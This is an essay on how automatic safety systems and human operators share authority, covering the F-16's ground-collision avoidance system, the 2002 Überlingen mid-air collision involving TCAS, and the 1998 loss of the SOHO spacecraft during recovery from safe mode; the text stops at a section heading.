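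The measure is in seconds because a height that is ample in one dive can be too little in another. At 530 knots, an aircraft descends about 1,100 feet in 1.5 seconds in a 55-degree dive, but only about 230 feet in a 10-degree dive. A fixed trigger height would be too high for the shallow dive or too low for the steep one. The F-22 programme nonetheless chose a preset altitude for its own version, keeping only the automatic manoeuvre from the F-16 system.

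Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, argue that the 1.5-second figure should hold for every type of aircraft, since the simulated recovery already accounts for how well each one manoeuvres. That is plausible, but the evidence came from test pilots in F-16s. The crew of a loaded transport might become uncomfortable much sooner.

### What happens when the pilot pushes back

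Fighter pilots insisted on the final say over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override Auto-GCAS at any time by moving the stick. The team changed its mind after extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots. Skoog explained that even a slight input in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below the minimum height the system was meant to maintain. In some pull-ups, a 0.3-second override caused a loss of hundreds of feet.

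Even so short an interruption matters, as one of the 1998 test runs shows. To imitate an unconscious pilot, the crew let the aircraft fall into a 55-degree dive at 530 knots, or 895 feet per second along the flight path. It was therefore losing altitude at 895 × sin 55°, or about 730 feet per second. At that rate, the aircraft would drop about 220 feet during a 0.3-second delay, before it started to pull up.

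The pull-up also uses height. If speed and force stay constant, the height lost before the aircraft is level is

height lost = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (32.2 feet per second squared), n is the force of the pull in g, and γ is the dive angle. A 5 g pull from this dive uses about 2,500 feet. If the pilot pushes at −1 g for the first 0.3 seconds, the dive also steepens by about one degree, which the pull-up then has to undo.

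| Pilot's action | Height lost before the aircraft is level |
|---|---|
| None; the system pulls 5 g at once | 2,520 feet |
| Holds the aircraft in the same dive for 0.3 seconds | 2,740 feet |
| Pushes at −1 g for 0.3 seconds | 2,820 feet |
| Pulls harder, to 7 g | 1,710 feet |

These figures leave out the roll and the time the force takes to build up, so they understate the effect of pushing. At 4 g per second, going from −1 g back to 5 g takes another 1.5 seconds. Since the fielded system may start with as little as 0.25 seconds to spare, an interruption of 0.3 seconds can use up the whole margin.

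The table also shows that pushing for a moment loses 300 feet, while pulling harder saves 800. The team's final arrangement in 1998 reflected this difference. During a recovery, the pilot could not roll or yaw the aircraft but could pull harder, up to the limit at which the wings would lose lift. To stop the recovery, the pilot could press a paddle switch at the base of the stick or push the stick with 19 pounds of force.

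This makes sense for a disoriented pilot, who is most likely to be wrong about which way is up and may roll the aircraft away from level while believing they are correcting it. Once the wings are level, pulling can only raise the flight path. The team therefore removed the inputs that a confused pilot would probably get wrong and kept the pull. They also let the pilot switch the recovery off, in case it was a mistake. Opposing the controls and switching off the system are separate actions, so a pilot cannot partly cancel a recovery with a small involuntary hand movement.

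Pilots of the later system can still add to the recovery's pull and can still cancel it, as they could in the 1998 test aircraft. The first pilot saved by the fielded system, in November 2014, added enough pull to reach 7 g. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the aircraft recovered 1,680 feet above the ground, roughly 1,300 feet higher than it would have without the pilot's help. (The same article elsewhere puts the first save at just over 500 feet, so the exact height is uncertain.) On cancelling, Fabara writes in *Keeping the warfighter safe* that a pilot could end the recovery at any time in the production version under test, and Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* mentions an override function. None of these accounts describes the lock-out of roll and yaw, so it is certain only for the test aircraft.

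The production version that Fabara describes also included an automatic recovery that a pilot can start on realising that they are disoriented, without waiting for a collision to become imminent. The pilot has to recognise the problem but does not need to know which way to move the stick.

An alert pilot may still have a good reason to cancel, because Auto-GCAS was designed to avoid the ground and its pull-up could bring the aircraft into the path of another above it. The laboratory developed a separate system to prevent collisions between aircraft, with nine possible escape manoeuvres, and then began combining the two so that avoiding one kind of collision would not cause the other.

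### How test pilots came to trust it

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from a society of air safety investigators, describes pilots' "fierce resistance" to the idea, despite the lives the system could save. Before the Air Force put Auto-GCAS into service, a research team interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown it (14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65). Lyons et al. and Koltai et al. both draw on those interviews.

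The pilots cared most that Auto-GCAS did not interrupt them. They reported that it never acted sooner than they would have. On the 1998 demonstration flight, the test pilot flew about 200 feet above the desert at more than 520 knots, over ridges and power lines, without one unwanted recovery. Pilots also valued the system's reliability, and the manoeuvre was familiar because they had been trained to level the wings and pull. Several trusted the system before they flew it because they respected the engineers who had built it.

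Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how much they had trusted Auto-GCAS at first and how much they trusted it now, compared with what they thought it could do. Most had started well below the line for calibrated trust and had moved close to it, but were still slightly sceptical. When asked how much automation they would accept, 64% chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The pilots with the least experience of the system gave the lowest ratings.

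Some of the distrust had little to do with the system's behaviour. The interviewers heard rumours that Auto-GCAS had failed in crashes of aircraft that did not carry it. Some pilots who believed they had flown with it had actually used a different system with a similar name. Some people in the Air Force also held that crashing into the ground "weeds out the weak" and that good pilots did not need such protection. Even supporters tended to recommend it for their colleagues without mentioning themselves, and a pilot who thinks only others need the system has no strong reason to leave it on.

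These findings are encouraging, but they come from an unusually favourable group. The pilots had helped to develop the system, had watched it work repeatedly and were recalling their earlier doubts. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too positive.

The Air Force then planned a four-year field study of ordinary squadron pilots, outlined in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* uses a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, taken shortly after the first installations, to model their acceptance of the system. The pilots' trust depended on their own characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situation, much as earlier research on automation would predict. The survey is better evidence about ordinary users than the interviews are. But few of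 the pilots could have experienced a real rescue when they answered it, and it could not show whether they had begun to fly differently.

### The worry about relying on it

Auto-GCAS works as intended only if pilots fly as though it were not there. Three of the 15 test pilots thought it would change how pilots fly, and two of them had worked with it long enough to have seen such changes in others. One pilot reported being more comfortable flying lower with the system on.

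The chevrons let pilots see a recovery coming and carry out their own manoeuvre first, which helped them to trust the system. But they also show an aggressive pilot how close to the ground the aircraft can go before the system takes over. Pilots who tested the system during development mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment in which only some pilots would see the chevrons, to find out whether those pilots would fly lower than the rest.

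The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of ground collisions. If that is right, a rough calculation suggests that pilots would have to get into otherwise fatal situations 50 times as often to cancel out the benefit. If the true figure were 80%, five times as often would be enough. Neither figure shows that a pilot can safely use the system as a low-flying aid, because the 98% refers to the kinds of accidents that happened before pilots had it. A pilot who skims a ridge expecting the system to pull up also depends on the accuracy of the map in a way that a disoriented pilot at 15,000 feet does not.

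### Aircraft saved, and what the count leaves out

Lockheed Martin credits Auto-GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Neither page is dated, and Lockheed Martin's describes installations in 2019 and 2020 as still planned, so the current total may well be higher.

Each save credited to Auto-GCAS probably prevented a crash. With many safety devices, it is hard to tell whether the person would have recovered anyway. Auto-GCAS activates only when a pilot has almost no time left to react, so few of the pilots it saved could have recovered on their own. This delay, which prevents nuisance activations, also makes the count of saves more credible.

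Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure over 103 test flights before it entered service. That record is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 in 560, and the test crews chose their manoeuvres in advance and checked their equipment carefully. The 98% figure is an estimate based on past accidents. Calculating a success rate in service would require knowing how many equipped F-16s hit the ground anyway, and neither Lockheed Martin nor the laboratory gives that number alongside its count of saves.

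The fatal crashes that people most often mention in connection with Auto-GCAS involved F-16s that did not have it. A 2001 crash killed a test pilot, Aaron George, and a photographer, Judson Brohmer. Two more F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in November and December 2014, while the Air Force was still installing the system. A pilot whom Auto-GCAS saved soon afterwards had known them both, and wrote that earlier installation might have prevented their deaths.

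That is less certain for the second of the two, who became disoriented on approach to landing. The 1998 version went into standby as soon as the pilot lowered the landing gear, because every normal landing would otherwise look like an imminent collision. Auto-GCAS also needs satellite navigation and a correct terrain map, and it cannot prevent a crash if the pilot has switched it off or the aircraft is too damaged to pull up.

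The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the F-16 version is being expanded and upgraded. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports that Israel's defence ministry signed a contract in December 2026, worth tens of millions of dollars, to equip its F-16s with a system that takes control when it detects an impending crash, even if the pilot is unconscious.

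## The Überlingen collision: a controller's order against a coordinated automatic escape

Airliners carry the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) to keep them from hitting each other. The F-16's ground-collision system flies its own recovery, but in 2002 TCAS only announced a maneuver, which the pilots had to fly. Its success therefore depended on the crews of both aircraft following its instructions.

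On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided above Überlingen, a German town near Lake Constance, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. One crew had followed the instructions of its automatic collision avoidance system (TCAS), and the other had not. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, recovered the flight recorders and the memory of one TCAS computer. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) uses them to reconstruct the last minutes almost second by second.

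### How two computers choose an escape

TCAS relies on transponders, radios that answer a query with the aircraft's identity and altitude. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, using the delay in each reply to calculate distance and its antenna to find direction. Every second, it recalculates how long it will be until each aircraft is closest. When two aircraft are heading for the same point, that time is roughly the distance between them divided by their closing speed. At Überlingen, the aircraft were 9.9 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots when the first warning sounded, which gives 50 seconds.

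That first warning is a traffic advisory, which above 20,000 feet comes about 48 seconds before the closest approach. It prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare, but they should not manoeuvre yet. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft are still due to pass too close vertically, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". TCAS never advises a turn because its horizontal data are too noisy, according to *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011).

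If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange data so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other to descend. They normally send the higher aircraft up so that the paths do not cross. The designers assumed that each pilot would react within five seconds, change the flight path at a quarter of a g and reach 1,500 feet per minute. If that does not separate the aircraft enough, a later advisory can call for 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction.

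Suppose two aircraft are 35 seconds from passing each other, one 400 feet above the other, when the advisories come. A crew that responds as the designers assumed will climb or descend about 710 feet in that time.

| Upper crew, advised to climb | Lower crew, advised to descend | Vertical gap as they pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stays level | Stays level | 400 feet |
| Climbs | Descends | 1,820 feet |
| Stays level | Descends | 1,110 feet |
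| Descends at 2,200 feet per minute, starting after two seconds | Descends | About 15 feet |

An upper crew that ignores its advisory and stays level still gains separation from the lower aircraft's descent. If it descends instead, it follows the lower aircraft down and can close the whole gap, which is worse than if neither crew had reacted. This example assumes the upper aircraft descends faster or sooner, because two identical descents would leave the original 400 feet between them. It also leaves out any later advisories, which might restore the separation.

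### The last fifty seconds

The Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The DHL Boeing 757 was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels with only two pilots aboard. Both were at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles, and the Swiss centre in Zurich was controlling both.

Five people sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander was flying under the supervision of an instructor in the right-hand seat, whom the BFU considered to be in command. Behind them were a navigator, a flight engineer and a copilot with no duties on that flight. The crew had noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display when it was 27 nautical miles away, and had been discussing it for more than a minute.

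| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory; the Boeing's copilot has just left his seat for the lavatory |
| 43 | The controller begins an order to the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | As the order ends, the Tupolev's commander pushes the nose down; the Tupolev receives an advisory to climb and the Boeing one to descend |
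| 34 | The Boeing's captain has switched off the autopilot and is starting down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory to climb; the instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 30 | The Tupolev's commander pulls back on the controls for about three seconds |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 27 | The commander pushes forward again, and the descent steepens to more than 2,000 feet per minute |
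| 22 | The Boeing receives an advisory to descend faster, and its captain complies |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft is ahead to their right; it is to their left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | The Tupolev receives an advisory to climb faster, and the copilot again points it out |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

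The pull at 30 seconds is the one moment when the Tupolev might have stopped descending. It may have been a late response to the advisory or to the copilot's remark, but the BFU thought the commander was only steadying a descent that had begun too abruptly.

Either plan would have worked if both aircraft had kept to it. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, showed that the first TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU concluded that the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Tupolev would have descended beneath a Boeing that stayed level. The Boeing descended because its captain followed his TCAS advisory, as he was required to do.

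An altitude difference of about 50 feet determined which aircraft received the advisory to climb. The Boeing was slightly lower, so its advisory was to descend. If the Boeing had been slightly higher, the Tupolev would probably have received an advisory to descend, which would have matched the controller's order.

TCAS could in principle have reversed the advisories once the Tupolev was clearly going the wrong way. But to prevent advisories from flipping back and forth, the software required, among other things, that the aircraft newly told to climb already be more than 100 feet above the other. The two aircraft stayed so close in altitude as they descended that they never met this condition. Engineers had developed a modification for such cases before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, it produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it.

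### Why the Tupolev crew kept descending

The controller's order to descend reached the crew before the TCAS advisory to climb. They had been watching an aircraft approach at their own altitude, and the controller had evidently seen it too and chosen a response. The commander was already pushing the nose down when the advisory sounded. The BFU believed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

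The controller repeated the order because the crew, who were discussing the contradiction, had not acknowledged it. The controller did not know about that discussion, and to the crew the second, more urgent order seemed to confirm the first. The controller added that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, which made a descent look even more sensible, but the Boeing was by then about 400 feet below that altitude.

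Seeing the Boeing's lights did not help the crew much, because on a moonless night at that height they had nothing against which to judge its altitude or path. The navigator remarked that it would pass beneath them, which was, if anything, a reason not to descend. The instructor was probably looking for it on the right, where the controller had wrongly said it was.

The written rules were also unclear. The Tupolev's flight manual described visual lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid, but it also prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control but also stated that pilots must follow an advisory that conflicted with a clearance. ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets international aviation rules, left pilots free to use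 their "best judgement and full authority". Its clearest warning against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory was in an annex of mainly technical specifications.

The crew also had little experience on which to base trust in TCAS. Russia did not require it for domestic flights, so the airline fitted it only to aircraft that flew to regions where it was compulsory. In the first half of 2002, the instructor made four international flights with TCAS and the commander made 12. According to the airline, neither had ever faced a real advisory. They had taken a 48-hour course but had not practised in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practised in one, but their exercises did not include an advisory that contradicted a controller.

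The copilot, who sat behind the others and had no official role, twice drew attention to the advisory. The instructor was the company's chief pilot and had made the decision without consulting anyone. The BFU found that the copilot was not assertive enough to make the instructor reconsider.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's page on the accident, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, is a little generous to the Tupolev's crew in reporting that each crew followed the procedures in which it had been trained. The Tupolev crew's manual banned manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, and the BFU named their descent against the advisory as an immediate cause. But the ban did not explain why an opposite manoeuvre is so dangerous. A crew that thinks of TCAS as a warning device on its own aircraft may reasonably prefer the judgement of a controller who can see both aircraft, but it has a strong reason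 not to descend if it knows that the other pilots are receiving the opposite advisory at that moment. The BFU listed ignorance of this coordination as one possible reason for the instructor's decision, along with confidence in controllers and doubts about TCAS, but could not establish which applied.

### One controller and a room without its usual warnings

TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground, so the controller could learn of one only if a pilot reported it. Under ICAO's procedures, controllers had to stop redirecting an aircraft only after its pilot had reported following an advisory. The Boeing's captain was flying alone at first, and then the controller's exchange with the Tupolev occupied the frequency. The Boeing's report came 23 seconds after its advisory, and another aircraft's call on a second frequency drowned out part of it. The radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds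 and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. By then the controller thought the conflict was over and had turned to another screen.

The controller also gave the order to descend a minute too late to keep the required separation. He had been handling a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen, which meant moving between two workstations with different frequencies and map scales while trying to reach Friedrichshafen on a telephone that did not work.

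A second controller was on the roster that night but had gone to rest in a lounge, a practice management had tolerated for years. Technicians were changing the computer system, and their work had disabled the on-screen alert for aircraft on conflicting paths. According to the BFU, that alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, early enough for a simple order to resolve the conflict before TCAS became involved. The controller on duty did not know the alert was disabled. An audible alert did sound 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

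The technicians had also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup had a fault. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment and tried 11 times to call Zurich. Two specialists in the Zurich control room could have helped, but nobody had told the controller why they were there.

The BFU listed the night staffing among the systemic causes. In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for Eurocontrol, Johnson argued that thin staffing alone was not the root of the problem. It was dangerous because nobody had assessed the risks of taking away so much equipment on a night when one person might be working alone. Johnson's argument is persuasive because either a second controller or the missing alert would probably have prevented the collision. Skyguide, the air traffic control company, accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management,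 according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

These failures put the aircraft in conflict, and the unclear rules about TCAS then weakened the last defence against a collision. Correcting only the rules would have left Zurich's controllers relying on a device meant for emergencies.

### Near-collisions over Japan and Switzerland

A very similar incident had occurred in Japan 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller confused the flight numbers of two Japan Airlines aircraft and ordered the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS advised the 747 to climb and the other aircraft, a DC-10, to descend. The 747's captain had already begun to descend and continued, while the DC-10's crew followed their advisory. The aircraft missed each other by roughly 135 metres after the 747's captain dived at the last moment. The violent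 dive injured about 100 people on board the 747.

In Japan, as at Überlingen, the crew had acted on the controller's order before the advisory sounded. The Japanese crew escaped because the captain saw the other aircraft in daylight and avoided it.

Advisories already officially took precedence when a third case occurred in June 2011. Near Fribourg in Switzerland, a Hahn Air business jet received an advisory to climb while a Germanwings Airbus received one to descend. A controller then cleared the business jet to descend, and its crew did so. The aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and about 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally. A clear rule had not been enough to stop the crew from abandoning the right advisory when a controller cleared them to do the opposite.

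### The precedence rule and what pilots do

In October 2002, the BFU urged ICAO to require pilots to follow an advisory regardless of any contrary order from a controller before, during or after it, unless compliance would be too dangerous. That is now the rule. A guide based on ICAO's provisions, IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, directs pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and to notify the controller immediately. (IATA is the airlines' trade association.)

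In studies, pilots comply with the rule far less than it would suggest. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* cites an earlier study in which pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently in 64% of cases, and in the wrong direction in 23%. Some of that 23% may have been flying by visual rules. Fortune (2015) reported a Eurocontrol study of more than 800 flights in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, and 36% failed to do so on follow-up alerts. None of those encounters ended in an accident.

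Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), of Eurocontrol, examined radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace and concluded that pilots often fly advisories incorrectly. FlightGlobal reports that the analysis covered 1,184 advisories lasting at least eight seconds. After eight seconds, pilots were complying correctly with 38% of first advisories, had not followed nearly 24%, and had moved opposite to the instruction in 33%.

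Eight seconds is a strict test because a pilot who takes the full five seconds to react and then pulls at a quarter of a g reaches 1,500 feet per minute only after about eight. But slowness cannot explain movement in the wrong direction, and opposite responses to "climb" and "descend" advisories reached 22%. Pilots flew fewer than a third of those advisories correctly, regardless of how long the advisories lasted.

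Pilots get little practice in responding to TCAS advisories. According to the *TCAS RA Survey*, airlines train crews in the more demanding advisories, such as those in which the two paths cross, only about 30% of the time. About 5% of pilots who had not followed an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. Michalski and Drozdowski also found aircraft flying every day with TCAS out of service, or in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no escape instructions.

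*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the international pilots' and controllers' associations, IFALPA and IFATCA, calls the trend alarming. But Eurocontrol acknowledged that its study could not directly determine how much safety had suffered. If a third of pilots move the wrong way and collisions remain extremely rare, most of these advisories cannot have been the only thing preventing a collision.

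### Unnecessary advisories and the limits of obedience

Many advisories arise from normal flying. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and its crew have clearance to stop at 35,000 feet, 1,000 feet below another aircraft. TCAS does not take the clearance into account and projects the climb forward. When the climbing aircraft passes 34,250 feet, it is 35 seconds from reaching the other's altitude at that rate. If the two are also converging horizontally, TCAS may advise the crew to level off, which they were about to do anyway. Such advisories made up 64% of the European sample.

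Olszta and Olson, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, collected data on 36,689 advisories around five US terminal areas to find out how common nuisance advisories are and what harm they do. Some aviation organisations wanted fewer of them, especially where TCAS reacts to separation that controllers consider safe. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* argues that frequent false alarms shape how pilots respond, so choices that suit individual pilots can be bad for the system as a whole. The F-16's designers feared that early recoveries would lead pilots to switch the system off, whereas an airline pilot can treat an advisory as a suggestion.

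Following a needless advisory to level off usually does very little harm, though, and the pilot cannot reliably tell which advisories are needless. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but noted that in those seconds they have no better information than TCAS provides. This argument is strong for a night-time encounter at high altitude, but weaker when the crew have evidence that TCAS lacks, such as a warning that they are about to hit the ground or stall. TCAS cannot detect aircraft without working transponders, and it relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports. It also stops issuing advisories close to the ground, and *AIRHILT* (2025), a study of tools for detecting conflicts around airports, notes that this makes it of limited use against runway collisions.

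The best rule therefore treats ignoring an advisory differently from manoeuvring against it. German guidance in force in 2002 let pilots disregard an advisory if they could see the other aircraft and were sure that no change of path was necessary, but told them never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. In the example of two aircraft 400 feet apart, a crew that stays level still passes 1,110 feet from a crew that complies. A pilot with good reason to distrust an advisory can usually ignore it safely, but not manoeuvre against it.

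Manufacturers have since reduced the pilot's part in the manoeuvre. Airbus offers one function that cuts the number of advisories in congested airspace and another that helps crews follow them. If the autopilot is on, the second function makes it fly the advisory without any action from the crew. Otherwise, the cockpit display guides the pilot. This should prevent slow starts, weak responses and accidental manoeuvres in the wrong direction. It would not necessarily have saved the Tupolev, whose commander had already taken over to carry out the controller's order. A pilot can still disconnect the autopilot, and a crew convinced that the controller knows better has the same reason to do so.

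## The SOHO spacecraft: operators who left safe mode too soon

The Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO) studies the Sun from a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. The European Space Agency (ESA) owns the spacecraft, and NASA has operated it since its launch in December 1995. On the night of 24–25 June 1998, its operators tried twice to bring it out of a protective state called safe mode. The spacecraft ended up spinning out of control, without power or radio contact.

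SOHO's operators had more than five hours to decide, while the Überlingen crews had less than a minute and the pilots of Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501, who lost their aircraft's automatic protections in flight, had a few minutes. NASA/ESA (1998), the report of a joint investigation board, found nothing wrong on board the spacecraft and traced the loss to errors on the ground.

### What safe mode is for

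A spacecraft enters safe mode by itself when it detects a fault. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, explain that the spacecraft usually switches off nonessential equipment, holds an orientation that gives it enough power, a stable temperature and the ability to receive commands, and then waits. Unlike the F-16's automatic pull-up, which removes the danger within seconds, safe mode leaves the cause of the problem in place and gives people time to find it.

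Safe-mode entries are fairly common. Pujari and colleagues use a database of 240 of them from 21 interplanetary spacecraft, or about 11 each. They count the time until normal work resumes as lost operation, and suggest that their estimates could encourage teams to resolve faults faster. This approach makes sense for planning a mission whose engines must run for weeks at a stretch, but it also gives operators a reason to hurry.

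SOHO's safe mode is called Emergency Sun Reacquisition. In this mode, a hard-wired circuit, independent of the computer that normally controls the spacecraft's orientation, fires small thrusters to keep the solar panels facing the Sun. The designers meant the mode to protect SOHO for at least 48 hours. Only operators on the ground can end it, and their first step is to let the computer take over the thrusters.

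### Three gyroscopes on one axis

SOHO's Sun sensors can detect when the spacecraft tips away from the Sun, but not when it rolls about the line to the Sun, because the Sun then stays in the same place in their view. SOHO carried three gyroscopes, all of which measured roll.

| Gyroscope | Normal job | Condition on the night |
|---|---|---|
| Gyro A | Roll control in safe mode | Not spinning |
| Gyro B | Detecting excessive roll and triggering safe mode | Running, at first with the wrong setting |
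| Gyro C | Roll control when the computer fires the thrusters | Running |

After SOHO entered safe mode, it switched to backup equipment, and the computer then used Gyro A as well. Both safe mode and the first step out of it therefore depended on a gyroscope that was not spinning.

In late 1996 the operators began to worry that SOHO's gyroscopes would wear out, partly because another European satellite had had trouble with its own. They decided to stop the gyroscopes when they were not needed. Stopping Gyro A was safe as long as an on-board function could restart it whenever safe mode began. The operators disabled that function before each calibration, and the usual shutdown sequence enabled it again afterwards.

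In February 1997, a member of the operations team gave a different command sequence the option of stopping Gyro A, but left out the command that re-enabled the restart function. An engineer from Matra Marconi Space, which led SOHO's construction, had explained by e-mail that every shutdown needed this command. Nobody outside the operations team knew about the option, which went unused for 16 months.

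The operators did not need to stop Gyro A on 24 June 1998, because an antenna scheduling problem had put the gyroscope calibration and the thruster manoeuvre on the same day. Previously they had calibrated the day before a manoeuvre. They still stopped the gyro, as the day's script specified, and from then on SOHO's safe mode had no working roll control.

A fault in another command sequence then left Gyro B at a high gain, so it read 20 times the true roll rate. SOHO was behaving normally, but at 23:16 UTC the false reading put it into safe mode for the fifth time since launch.

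### From false alarm to lost contact

The NASA/ESA timeline runs for five and a half hours.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:16 | Gyro B's false reading triggers safe mode |
| 01:25 | The operators begin the recovery |
| 01:52 | They correct Gyro B's gain |
| 02:20 | The computer takes over, using Gyro A to control roll |
| 02:34 | The thrusters begin to spin the spacecraft |
| 02:35 | Gyro B correctly detects the spin and triggers safe mode again |
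| 03:21 | The operators begin a second recovery |
| 03:53 | They switch Gyro B off |
| 04:20 | The computer takes over again, still using Gyro A |
| 04:35 | The thrusters begin to spin the spacecraft again |
| 04:38 | SOHO tips more than five degrees from the Sun and enters safe mode a third time |
| 04:43 | Contact ends |

The thrusters fired because of a correction that would have been right for a working gyroscope. Even on a motionless spacecraft, a running gyroscope gives a small false reading, called its drift bias, so the computer subtracts a stored value. Gyro A's was −2.83 millionths of a radian per second, or about 0.6 degrees an hour. But a stopped gyroscope reads zero. Once the computer had subtracted the stored value, a spacecraft that was not rolling seemed to be turning at 0.6 degrees an hour. The computer added up this imaginary roll for a little over 14 minutes:

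apparent error = 2.83 × 10⁻⁶ radians per second × 866 seconds ≈ 0.0025 radians ≈ 0.14 degrees

It then fired the thrusters to turn SOHO back. A working gyroscope would have registered the turn, and the thrusters would have stopped. Gyro A still read zero, so the apparent error remained and the thrusters kept firing, spinning the spacecraft faster.

Gyro B cut this spin-up short after 44 seconds. During the second recovery, with Gyro B off, the spin-up lasted nearly four minutes. By the end, SOHO was turning at about 7 degrees per second, according to Vandenbussche's *SOHO's Recovery* (ESA, 1999). That was far beyond what safe mode could handle. Like a top, a fast-spinning body swings sideways when pushed, so the thruster firings meant to point SOHO back at the Sun destabilised it further.

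The operators had missed another problem for much longer. Three of the four regulators that let the batteries supply power had switched themselves off between January 1997 and May 1998. The board found no evidence that this contributed to the loss of control, but the shutdowns may have shortened SOHO's last transmission.

### Which gyroscope was wrong?

Before the operators switched Gyro B off, Gyro A showed a roll rate of zero, while Gyro B showed one that varied. Either Gyro B was faulty and SOHO was steady, or Gyro A was not working and SOHO was rolling.

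Both explanations fit both readings, so the operators could not tell from the disagreement alone which reading was correct. Vandenbussche notes that they expected Gyro A to read zero in safe mode. A successful safe mode keeps the roll rate at zero, but a stopped gyroscope also reads zero, however fast the spacecraft is rolling. Gyro B had given a false alarm a few hours earlier, which may have made it easier to suspect, although the operators had since corrected its gain.

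To tell the explanations apart, the operators needed a check that would come out differently depending on which was true.

| Check | If Gyro B is faulty and SOHO is steady | If Gyro A is stopped and SOHO is rolling |
|---|---|---|
| Read Gyros A and B again | A reads zero, B does not | A reads zero, B does not |
| Find out whether Gyro A is spinning | It is | It is not |
| Compare Gyro A's readings with the record of thruster firings | The reading changes when the roll thrusters fire | The reading stays at zero |
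| Read Gyro C | Close to zero | Agrees with Gyro B |

Gyro C was running and could have settled the disagreement between the other two gyros, though the NASA/ESA report does not discuss this check, and the limited data that SOHO sent in safe mode may not have included Gyro C's reading. The other two useful checks were available. The board concluded that checking whether Gyro A was spinning, at any time during the emergency, would have prevented the loss. This is convincing because finding that it was not spinning would have explained its zero reading and shown the operators what to restart.

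The recovery script required the operators to check that Gyro A was spinning on entry into safe mode and to examine three frames of data that SOHO had stored just before the entry, but they did neither.

This was partly because the old control room could not conveniently display the stored frames, a problem that a 1994 report had described but nobody had fixed. A new control room could display them. The team was working there at the first safe-mode entry, but did not call up the frames and moved to the old room four minutes later. The gyroscopes' spin status was hard to read in the new room, according to the failure diagram in the NASA/ESA report.

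Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, argues that the operators' wrong diagnosis raises questions about the information they had, and that the board left these questions unanswered. She has a point, since people are more likely to skip a check when the display makes it awkward. Still, the operators could have looked at the recorded data from before the safe-mode entry, and with 48 hours, they had time for a slow search.

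Switching Gyro B off was also a poor decision given what the operators knew. Leaving it on might have caused another needless safe-mode entry and some lost observing time if it was faulty, but if it was working correctly, switching it off removed the alarm that had just stopped a dangerous spin. The operators could also have left SOHO in safe mode while they checked whether the gyro was faulty.

The Matra Marconi Space engineer and the operations team's mission manager decided by themselves that a key component had failed, although standard procedure called for a formal review board first. It was nearly midnight in Maryland, and no ESA or NASA managers were available.

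### Forty-eight hours that the team did not use

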